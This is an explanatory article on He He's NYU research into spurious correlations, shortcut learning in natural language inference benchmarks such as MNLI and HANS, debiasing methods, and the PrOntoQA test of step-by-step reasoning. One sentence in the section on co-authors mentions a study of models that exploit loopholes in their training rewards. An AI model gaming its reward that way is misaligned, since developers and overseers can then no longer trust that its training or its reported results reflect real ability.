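# He He's research at NYU on spurious correlations, robustness and reasoning in language models

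## What is a spurious correlation, and what has He He's group studied?

He He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University (NYU). She works on natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with human language. Much of her research concerns how language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can answer correctly by following accidental patterns in their training data and then fail where those patterns no longer hold. Since 2022 she has also studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and whether its steps are sound.

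According to the NYU Center for Data Science's profile *He He*, she earned her PhD at the University of Maryland, was a postdoc at Stanford and spent a year at Amazon Web Services working on dialogue systems before she came to NYU. She is now one of six faculty members who lead the NYU Machine Learning for Language group, or ML². Her early studies used data that two of the other leaders helped build. Samuel Bowman worked on the training set MNLI, and Tal Linzen worked on the test set HANS, which exposed a flaw in models trained on MNLI.

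In a statement on the page *He He* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, she wrote that a learning system must avoid "catastrophic failure when facing unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) scenarios". She said her group wants to know which differences between training and use are dangerous and how to reduce the danger.

Most of the work has co-authors, four of whom appear repeatedly. Lifu Tu did most of the work for *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) as an intern at Amazon; he is now a research scientist at Salesforce, according to his page *About me*. Nitish Joshi began his doctorate under He He in 2020 and had moved to Google DeepMind by the time *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that exploit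 loopholes in their training rewards, appeared. Xiang Pan joined her as a master's student in 2021 and stayed at NYU for a doctorate in data science. Abulhair Saparov built the reasoning test PrOntoQA with her while he was at NYU and is now an assistant professor at Purdue University, where he gave the talk *Can/Will LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2025).

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

He He began her talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) with six short film reviews. The three favourable ones end in an exclamation mark and the three unfavourable ones do not. A model trained on these six might learn to recognise praise, or it might just as well learn to look for the exclamation mark, since either rule classifies all six correctly. The two rules give different answers only on a new review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", which is unfavourable but ends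 in an exclamation mark.

The link between the exclamation mark and the favourable label is a spurious correlation, which is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule that uses such a link to give right answers without doing the intended task. Many authors do not distinguish between the two. Tu and colleagues, for instance, use "spurious correlations" for the prediction rules themselves.

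He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, put the idea in terms of probability. Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q the distribution behind the test data, and let b(x) be some feature of an input x, such as a final exclamation mark. The feature is a source of bias if

p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)),

which means that the probability of the label y, given the feature, differs between training and test. The feature itself may be just as common in both. In the six film reviews an exclamation mark makes a favourable label certain; among the reviews that people actually write, it plainly does not.

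This is a looser notion than the one in statistics textbooks. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from the statistical sense, in which two variables appear related through coincidence or some outside factor. In language, the suspect feature often does matter. The word "not" changes what a sentence means, so a model can't ignore it, but "not" alone doesn't determine whether one sentence contradicts another. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such features from those that have no bearing on the label, such as the punctuation of a review.

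Whether a shortcut does harm depends on the data the model is used on. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

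### Natural language inference and the word-overlap shortcut

The group's early evidence comes largely from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The labels for these three cases are entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11" have the label entailment, because anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the hypothesis.

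This pair comes from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of about 433,000 pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The premises come from ten kinds of English text, including government reports, telephone conversations and fiction. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training portion has 392,702 pairs. For the test portion, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label was used.

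Ten of the eleven words in the Boston hypothesis also occur in the premise. A model could get the label right by working out that "got" means "received". It could also ignore the meaning and use the word-overlap shortcut, which is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all or most of the hypothesis's words.

The shortcut fits MNLI well. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked at the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled otherwise, so the rule is right about 89% of the time. The 261 are counterexamples, training examples that go against a spurious correlation. (Tu and colleagues counted 727.) Even the 261 may do little to discourage the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care".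 A model can handle those by adding a second crude rule, that a missing negation means contradiction.

The pattern comes from how workers wrote the sentences. A worker who needs an entailed sentence quickly can delete a few words from the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs of this in SNLI, an older dataset built with the same method from image captions. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. For contradictions, workers used words such as "nobody" and "never". The instructions may also have influenced word choice. Their example of a sentence entailed by two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the finished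 data.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task requires the premise, and always choosing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy. The classifier reached 67% on SNLI and 54% on MNLI.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a test set designed so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. In one example, the premise is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The manager saw the tourists". The premise ends with the exact words of the hypothesis, but in the premise the actors saw the tourists, and the manager may or may not have. A model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer "entailment".

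HANS has 30,000 pairs, a thousand from each of 30 sentence templates. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows from the premise, so a model cannot score well by never answering "entailment". When the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, the probability of entailment is about 0.89 in MNLI and 0.5 in HANS, which is an example of He, Zha and Wang's inequality.

McCoy and colleagues also designed HANS to make other explanations for a failure less likely. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction (a doctor can visit a lawyer and a lawyer a doctor), so that plausibility would not be a clue. Where a template depended on a verb's behavior, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. People find HANS harder than MNLI but can do it. Three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers 76%, and the crowd workers did about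 equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested all scored high on MNLI but mostly got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right.

### Why a high test score does not reveal the shortcut

Researchers normally test a model on held-out data, which they set aside from the same collection as the training examples. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same accidental pattern.

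Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training pictures did not indicate that shape was the intended feature.

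McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or about 7 in 10,000. If the test data contain the same share, a model that applies the shortcut whenever every word overlaps would get all of these pairs wrong but lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. With Tu and colleagues' higher count, the loss is still under a fifth of a point, too small to notice when comparing models by overall accuracy.

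Changing the topic of the test data does not help much either. MNLI has a second test set with five kinds of text that are missing from the training data, including letters and face-to-face conversation. Williams and colleagues meant it to show how well a model handles unfamiliar styles. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on it, close to the 53.9% it scored on familiar kinds of text. The premises were new, but workers had written the hypotheses in the same way and left the same clues. Out-of-distribution data can therefore differ in subject and style but still contain the same spurious correlation. To expose a shortcut, a researcher has to suspect it first and then find or write examples where it gives a different answer from the intended rule. A challenge set like HANS tests the shortcuts its makers thought of, so a model that scores well on it may still rely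 on others.

### From labels to reasoning steps

In both halves of her work, He He studies whether a model reaches the right answer for the right reason. The material that she and her colleagues have for answering this question has changed.

The early studies tested classifiers such as BERT, which are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of ordinary text, for instance by filling in missing words. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as the pairs in MNLI. The resulting classifier outputs only a label, so researchers have to use its mistakes to infer what rule it follows.

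Newer language models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model given that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that no carnivore is herbivorous can write that Fae is a carnivore before concluding that Fae is not herbivorous. A researcher can check that intermediate step against the premises, whereas a model that answers only "true" or "false" can be right half the time by guessing.

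From 2019 to 2022, the group's studies of spurious correlations mostly compared labels on in-distribution data with labels on challenge sets. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) instead used PrOntoQA to grade each written step of a logical proof. They distrusted the final label because a model may simply recall the answer if the relevant facts appeared in its pre-training data, and because a reasoning test can itself contain spurious correlations.

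## What makes a language model rely less on spurious correlations?

In her talk *Guarding Against Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Understanding*, He He described better learning algorithms and better data coverage as two kinds of remedy. Both build on the few counterexamples to a spurious correlation that a training set usually contains. Researchers can change the training so that these examples have more influence, or add similar examples to the data.

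### Training on what the shortcut cannot explain

The group's first method requires the researcher to name the shortcut in advance. He and colleagues called it DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". It trains two models in turn. The first sees only a crude part of the input, such as the hypothesis without its premise, or hand-made features such as which words the two sentences share. That is too little to do the task properly, so its right answers probably come from a known bias. The researchers then freeze this model and train a second one, which sees the whole input, on the sum of the two models' scores:

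minimize over φ: E[ L( f_s(I(x)) + f_d(x; φ), y ) ]

Here I(x) is the crude part of the input x, f_s is the frozen model, f_d is the second model, with adjustable parameters φ, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers, and E is the average over the training data. Only f_d is used at test time.

With the standard loss for classifiers, adding the two models' scores is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for each label and rescaling. Suppose the frozen model gives entailment a probability of 98% because all the words overlap, while the second model still gives the labels roughly equal probability. If the pair really is an entailment, the combined prediction is nearly right, and the second model learns almost nothing from it. If the pair is a counterexample, the combined prediction is badly wrong, and only the second model can change to correct it.

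With ordinary training, BERT almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. He and colleagues measured its F1 score on the non-entailed pairs, which combines how many of them a model finds with how often its "non-entailment" answers are right. BERT scored 7.8 out of 100 on the part of HANS that tests plain word overlap. Residual fitting with hand-made features raised this to 70.9 but lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.7%. An older, weaker network's MNLI accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% to 58.8%. Deleting every training pair that the first model got right reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7%.

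He and colleagues also added an artificial bias by writing a label at the start of each hypothesis. When that label was reliable in 90% of the training pairs and random in the test pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy and DRiFt models lost at most about 5. When it was reliable in every training pair, all the models ended up guessing. DRiFt failed in that case because its second model had no counterexamples to learn from.

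### Pre-training and the few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues looked for improvements that don't depend on knowing the shortcut. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text (160 gigabytes rather than 16), and with a copy of BERT that had no pre-training. They fine-tuned one set of models on MNLI and tested it on HANS. They fine-tuned another on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, and tested it on PAWS, a challenge set of pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. One PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

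| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so the model without pre-training had learned nothing useful for it. Model size and pre-training text both made a large difference. On PAWS, the best model gained only two points, and BERT-base did worse than the same model without pre-training.

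Tu and colleagues proposed that pre-trained models rely less on spurious correlations because they learn more from the few counterexamples already in the training set. This is a narrower explanation than the idea that pre-training gives a model general knowledge of language, which carries over to sentences unlike any in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap in MNLI. They then ranked all non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, and most pre-trained models were near chance once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop.

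This is good evidence that high-overlap counterexamples matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 727, because the 6.4% cut removed about 25,000 pairs, most of which must have had less than complete overlap.

Pre-training did little for PAWS, even though Tu and colleagues counted 247 counterexamples in QQP too. To see how hard each pattern is to learn, they trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates. On PAWS, the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all the examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be enough for a simple pattern but far too few for a harder one.

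Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training set), where many researchers would stop, but accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until around the tenth. Researchers who choose the final model by its ordinary test score will therefore tend to stop too early. BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in an earlier study, and Tu and colleagues raised that to 62.5%, largely by training for longer.

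Their last remedy was multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets at once. The datasets share the main network, but each has its own final layer. With QQP as the main task and inference data as the extra training data, BERT-base rose from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%, with no loss on QQP. These are large gains, though 51.7% is still about what random guessing would give. With MNLI as the main task, BERT-base rose from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS, while RoBERTa-base fell from 74.1% to 72.8%, a difference within the noise.

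The challenge sets among the extra datasets don't seem to explain the improvement, since leaving HANS out of the mixture lowered BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from QQP itself, and accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, nearly back to where it had been without the extra data. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. This is a more convincing test than the one on MNLI, because removing so few examples made the difference. Tu and colleagues concluded that neither pre-training nor multi-task learning lets a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data.

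### Writing new counterexamples

Counterfactually augmented data, one way of producing more counterexamples, has not reliably made models generalize better. Workers create it by making the smallest edit that changes an example's label, for instance turning "eating" into "drinking". Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that models learned the kinds of edit they had seen and sometimes neglected others. RoBERTa models trained on examples edited by inserting words scored 67.8% on examples edited by replacing words, while models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 75.2%. Edited data helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. It also strengthened models' existing tendency to associate negation with contradiction. Because workers often added a negation to create a contradiction,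 accuracy on negated pairs that were not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

### Which correlations should a model ignore?

So far the aim has been to weaken a model's reliance on a suspect feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argued that for many features in language this aim is partly mistaken. They used two quantities from the study of causation. For a feature x_i in an example with label y, the probability of necessity is

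PN = p( Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, the rest of the input, Y = y ),

where Y(X_i ≠ x_i) is the label the example would have if something else stood in the feature's place. It measures how likely the label is to change if the feature changes. The probability of sufficiency runs the other way:

PS = p( Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, the rest of the input, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how likely adding a feature is to produce the label y in an example that has neither. It varies by sentence, so Joshi and colleagues average it over sentences and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

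In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, because another director's name would leave the review just as favourable, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review would not improve it. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing. A model should ignore the director's name, but it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

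To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and then labeled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The samples are tiny, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is wide. By this measure, the word-overlap shortcut involves a feature that a good model needs.

That complicates testing, because a researcher can swap a director's name and check that the answer stays the same, but has to keep word overlap in place and change something else, which may introduce a new difficulty. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. On non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, while BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such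 as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as the shortcut. The MNLI scores may also overstate the models' ability, because the crude rule about missing negations handles about half of the complete-overlap counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted.

The distinction also affects what balancing the data can do. Joshi and colleagues sampled MNLI so that the three labels were equally common within both the high-overlap and the low-overlap pairs. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Although overlap no longer predicted the label, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern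 Canada is cold. When they repeated the test with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks added to some hypotheses, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Erasing word overlap, a necessary feature, hurt the model's performance. The erasure procedure repeatedly removes from the model's internal representation whatever a simple classifier can use to detect the feature. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could no longer detect word overlap well, and accuracy on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs dropped sharply. Erasing the exclamation mark feature made no significant difference.

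Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature after several debiasing methods. They reported that word overlap stayed as easy to recover or became easier, while punctuation became harder. In their table, though, punctuation became slightly easier to recover with debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model. On their scale, where higher means easier, punctuation scored 47.6 with ordinary training and 48.5 with debiased focal loss, compared with 10.2 with balanced sampling and 42.9 with a method that resembles residual fitting. Breaking the link between a feature and the label therefore doesn't reliably make even an irrelevant feature harder to recover.

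The paper acknowledges limits to its framework. Nobody observes the label an example would have had if its wording were different, so people have to judge altered sentences to estimate the two probabilities. Under the strict definition, nearly every feature in language is spurious to some degree, because context can almost always change its effect. Knowing that a feature is necessary also doesn't show researchers how to train a model to use it properly. The paper suggests that larger language models might help, since they have learned more constructions and can learn a task from instructions or a few examples.

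### Do post-trained models still learn spurious correlations?

The models in these studies had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them to output labels, so the results are weak evidence of how today's assistants score on HANS. Developers now turn a pre-trained model into an assistant by post-training it on a mixture of datasets that each teach some behavior, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests, and this mixture can contain its own accidental patterns.

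Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that models do learn spurious correlations. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said no and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. They built a program that writes prompts with various combinations of features, scores the replies for a chosen fault and concentrates on the features that produced it. It found misplaced behavior in every model they tested, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user without justification on 52% of the prompts the program ended up with. Because the program searches for failures, that figure doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary use. Most of the faults persisted when the prompt was changed slightly.

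The companies behind those models don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples reject a false premise, as when someone asks when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true premises in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of data. Either removing the misleading examples or adding questions with true premises reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of false premises. Tu and colleagues' results suggested much the same remedy for classifiers.

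Larger models still rely on a spurious correlation if it is strong enough in their training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% right with the familiar pattern and 40% when the same kind of fact was written in another area's pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 93% and 42%. Instruction tuning did not remove the effect. GPT-4o showed similar drops on existing data, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data, and because their procedure counts a phrasing as familiar if the model answers it correctly, which creates some of the gap. They did not test reasoning models.

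The training method also matters, but its effect varies by task. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models on data with a planted bias in 10% or 90% of the examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates approved answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from better and worse answers. In one question-answering task, the planted bias was that the approved answer was always "no answer". Raising the share of biased examples from 10% to 90% cut the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning from 46.5% to 10.8%, but that of DPO only from 30.9% to 28.4%. In arithmetic problems whose training answers all lay between 1 and 5, the same increase raised the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning from 53.8% to 64.3%, which was still below both DPO and KTO.

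### Do more counterexamples always help?

Joshi and He's results suggest that adding training examples doesn't help if the new examples are too much alike. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where a perfectly balanced training set was the worst choice. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, and counted a run as successful if the model reached 100% on a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

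Models with two layers and two attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions) succeeded in none of 30 runs when the shortcut was right half the time. They succeeded in 13 runs when it was right 70% of the time and in 23 when it was right 90% of the time. For one-layer models with a single head, successes fell from 10 to 2 to none across the same three levels.

Chou and Hoang's explanation resembles residual fitting without the separate first model. When the shortcut usually works, the network learns it quickly, and the examples it fits then produce little training signal. The counterexamples provide most of the remaining signal, and a network with enough capacity can reorganize itself around the real rule. This shift doesn't occur with balanced data because the network never comes to rely on the shortcut. Their measurements of the training signal fit this account,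 but they did not test it by intervening on the mechanism.

The result is narrow. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, the same two-layer design succeeded in every run on balanced data, and in one task with three possible labels, a one-layer model did best. Counterexamples also made up a tenth of the training set in the 90% condition, about 1,600 examples, whereas MNLI has 727, fewer than one in 500.

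## What did PrOntoQA show about how language models reason?

Saparov and He graded written proofs with a test called PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering), a program that generates logic questions together with their proofs. Because another program does the grading, the English has to be very simple and each question has exactly one correct proof.

### How the program writes a question

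The program first creates an ontology, a single chain of three to ten categories linked by "every X is a Y" relations. For example, every cat is a carnivore, and every carnivore is a mammal. A category can also have a property: carnivores are not herbivorous.

To make a proof, the program picks a category at random, puts an individual in it ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain. Each move, or hop, applies the rule that logicians call modus ponens:

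from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a).

The step from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" is one hop. After a set number of hops, the program stops at either a category or a property and turns the last conclusion into a true-or-false question. It negates the conclusion half the time, so "true" and "false" are equally common answers. The program then uses a small grammar to translate every formal statement into an English sentence. The researchers can run the same grammar in reverse to recover the logic from a sentence a model writes.

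The categories usually have invented names such as "wumpus" and "zumpus", so a model can't rely on recall and must use the facts in the question. For comparison, Saparov and He also made "true" ontologies, which use real words and real facts, and "false" ones, which use real words in random relations, such as "All mammals are cats".

The first version of PrOntoQA had a shortcut. If the question was whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, exactly one sentence in the text would end in "is a vertebrate" or "is not a vertebrate", and a model could copy the answer from it without checking whether it applied to Sally. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback, got almost every label right on these questions. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".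 Both phrases then appeared in the text, and only the chain of categories showed which one applied to Sally.

### How Saparov and He graded the reasoning

A parser turns each sentence of the model's answer back into logic, and the grading program checks whether it follows from the question and the earlier sentences. Every sentence counts as a step, even if it only copies a fact from the question, and each step gets three grades.

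The grade for validity depends on which rules of inference the step needs. A strictly valid step needs only the rules used in the correct proof, which are copying a fact and modus ponens. A broadly valid step needs one more sound rule, which combines "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". All other steps are invalid.

A proof step is atomic if it makes only one inference. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but not atomic, because it skips the intermediate step "Fae is a carnivore".

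To judge utility, the program compares the step with the correct proof. A misleading step starts from the correct proof but leads away from it. If the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous, moving from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but doesn't help. Only the step that leaves the correct proof counts as misleading, so later valid steps on the wrong path still get full marks.

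A whole proof is correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps connects the given facts to the right conclusion, even if the proof includes mistakes elsewhere. Under the strictest measure, every step on the path must be strictly valid, atomic and not misleading. For their main results, Saparov and He used the most permissive measure, valid proof accuracy, which also accepts skipped and broadly valid steps.

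### A wrong answer from a valid step

One question in the paper is whether Alex, who is a zumpus, is hot. Its facts place nine categories in this chain, where each arrow means "every X is a Y":

jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Dumpuses are not hot, so the correct proof goes from zumpus to dumpus in four hops and to "not hot" in a fifth, which makes the answer "false". The distractor is a rule that yumpuses, which are not in the chain, are hot.

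InstructGPT made the first four hops correctly. Two rules then applied to Alex the dumpus. One would have settled the question, but the model used the other and concluded that Alex is a vumpus, a valid but misleading step. It next concluded that Alex is a numpus, the top of the chain, where no more rules apply. The model then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, which put Alex back at the bottom of the chain. It worked back up to zumpus, used the rule that zumpuses are feisty to conclude that Alex is feisty, and answered "true". A checker that looked only for invalid steps would have flagged the made-up rule, two hops after the proof had gone wrong.

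### What the models got right and wrong

Saparov and He ran their main experiments over three days in September 2022, on six models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and one new question. They varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the kind of ontology and the order of the facts, which was either bottom-up (the order in which the proof needs them) or top-down (the reverse). They ran 48 experiments, each with 400 questions.

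Only the most capable model tested, text-davinci-002, did better than what the paper calls chance. It handled one-hop and three-hop problems well, but its valid proof accuracy was 54.5% on five-hop problems with invented words and top-down order.

The paper describes this result too as chance, which would be fair for true-or-false labels, but whole proofs are much harder to guess. In the Alex question, one of the two rules that apply to each category from zumpus to dumpus leads to a broader category, and the other leads to a property. A program that picked between them at random would get all five hops right with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. InstructGPT did far better than that, though 54.5% is still a poor score on such simple questions.

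Most of the individual steps were sound. In the five-hop experiments with invented words, the paper reports that 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, too much to be explained by rounding. The paper also gives 93.2% as the share of steps that were strictly valid, atomic and not misleading, which is a narrower group, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Sentences that only copy facts from the question also raise the share of valid steps. In the correct answer about Alex, six of the eleven sentences are copies. The figures still suggest that invalid steps were uncommon, but they overstate how often the model made a correct deduction.

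Saparov and He then found the first faulty step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, it was most often a valid, atomic but misleading step, as in the Alex example. For smaller models, it was more often an invalid step or a skipped one.

The right answers mostly seem to have come with sound reasoning. Across the 48 experiments, label accuracy closely tracked valid proof accuracy but matched the strictest measure poorly. If the models had mostly guessed, they would still have got about half of the labels right in settings where few of their proofs were correct. The close match with valid proof accuracy therefore suggests that guessing wasn't the main source of right answers, and Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning here. Because label accuracy is an average over each experiment, it doesn't guarantee that any one right answer had a sound proof.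 Its use as a measure of reasoning also depends on the distractor, without which InstructGPT could have found the labels by matching phrases.

### Were these failures of planning?

Saparov and He found that InstructGPT nearly always took a valid step but often took one that didn't lead to the goal. They therefore called language models greedy reasoners, since a greedy procedure in computer science takes whatever looks best at each point without checking where it leads. In their view, InstructGPT lacked proof planning, the ability to choose the deduction that leads to the goal when several are valid.

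They generated text with a method also called "greedy", which always takes the most probable next word. To test whether that method caused the failures, they had InstructGPT write 40 different answers to each of 100 five-hop questions. They grouped the answers that amounted to the same proof and chose the group with the highest total score, based on the probabilities the model gave to the words. Proof accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.545 for the greedy method. In one example, the model gave the words of a wrong proof an average probability of about 98%, and those of the correct proof about 95%, so a more thorough search for probable text would not have helped.

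They also tried to teach the model to recover from wrong turns. Some of its correct proofs already contained a misleading step, but the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. So they wrote new worked examples that used depth-first search, which follows one path to its end, goes back to the last fork and tries another. With these examples, the model got 55% of 100 questions right, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Both tests therefore rule out a large improvement, but not a modest one.

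These results support the view that choosing steps was harder for InstructGPT than carrying them out. They are weaker evidence about its ability to plan several steps ahead, because the questions hardly require it. Each category has at most one broader category and one property, so a model can solve every question by using the category's property if it is the one in the question and otherwise moving to the broader category. This requires looking only one step ahead. In the Alex example, and in the wrong proofs printed for a similar question, InstructGPT moved past the category whose property it needed. It may have been continuing the pattern of its previous sentences. A model that made every other step correctly, but chose at random between using the needed property and moving past it, would complete half of its proofs, which is close to the observed 54.5%. The group later tested longer lookahead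 directly in its experiments on search.

*Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2023) provides better evidence that the models lacked planning. It describes LEAP, a system that builds explicit planning into each choice of inference. On PrOntoQA questions with invented words, LEAP did better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in every comparison, but the test scored only the final labels.

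The original study is also narrow, covering one main rule of deduction, at most five hops, very simple sentences and effectively one capable model. Saparov and He point out that mathematical proofs have far more possible steps at each stage, so planning should matter more there.

### Can models reason from premises that contradict what they have learned?

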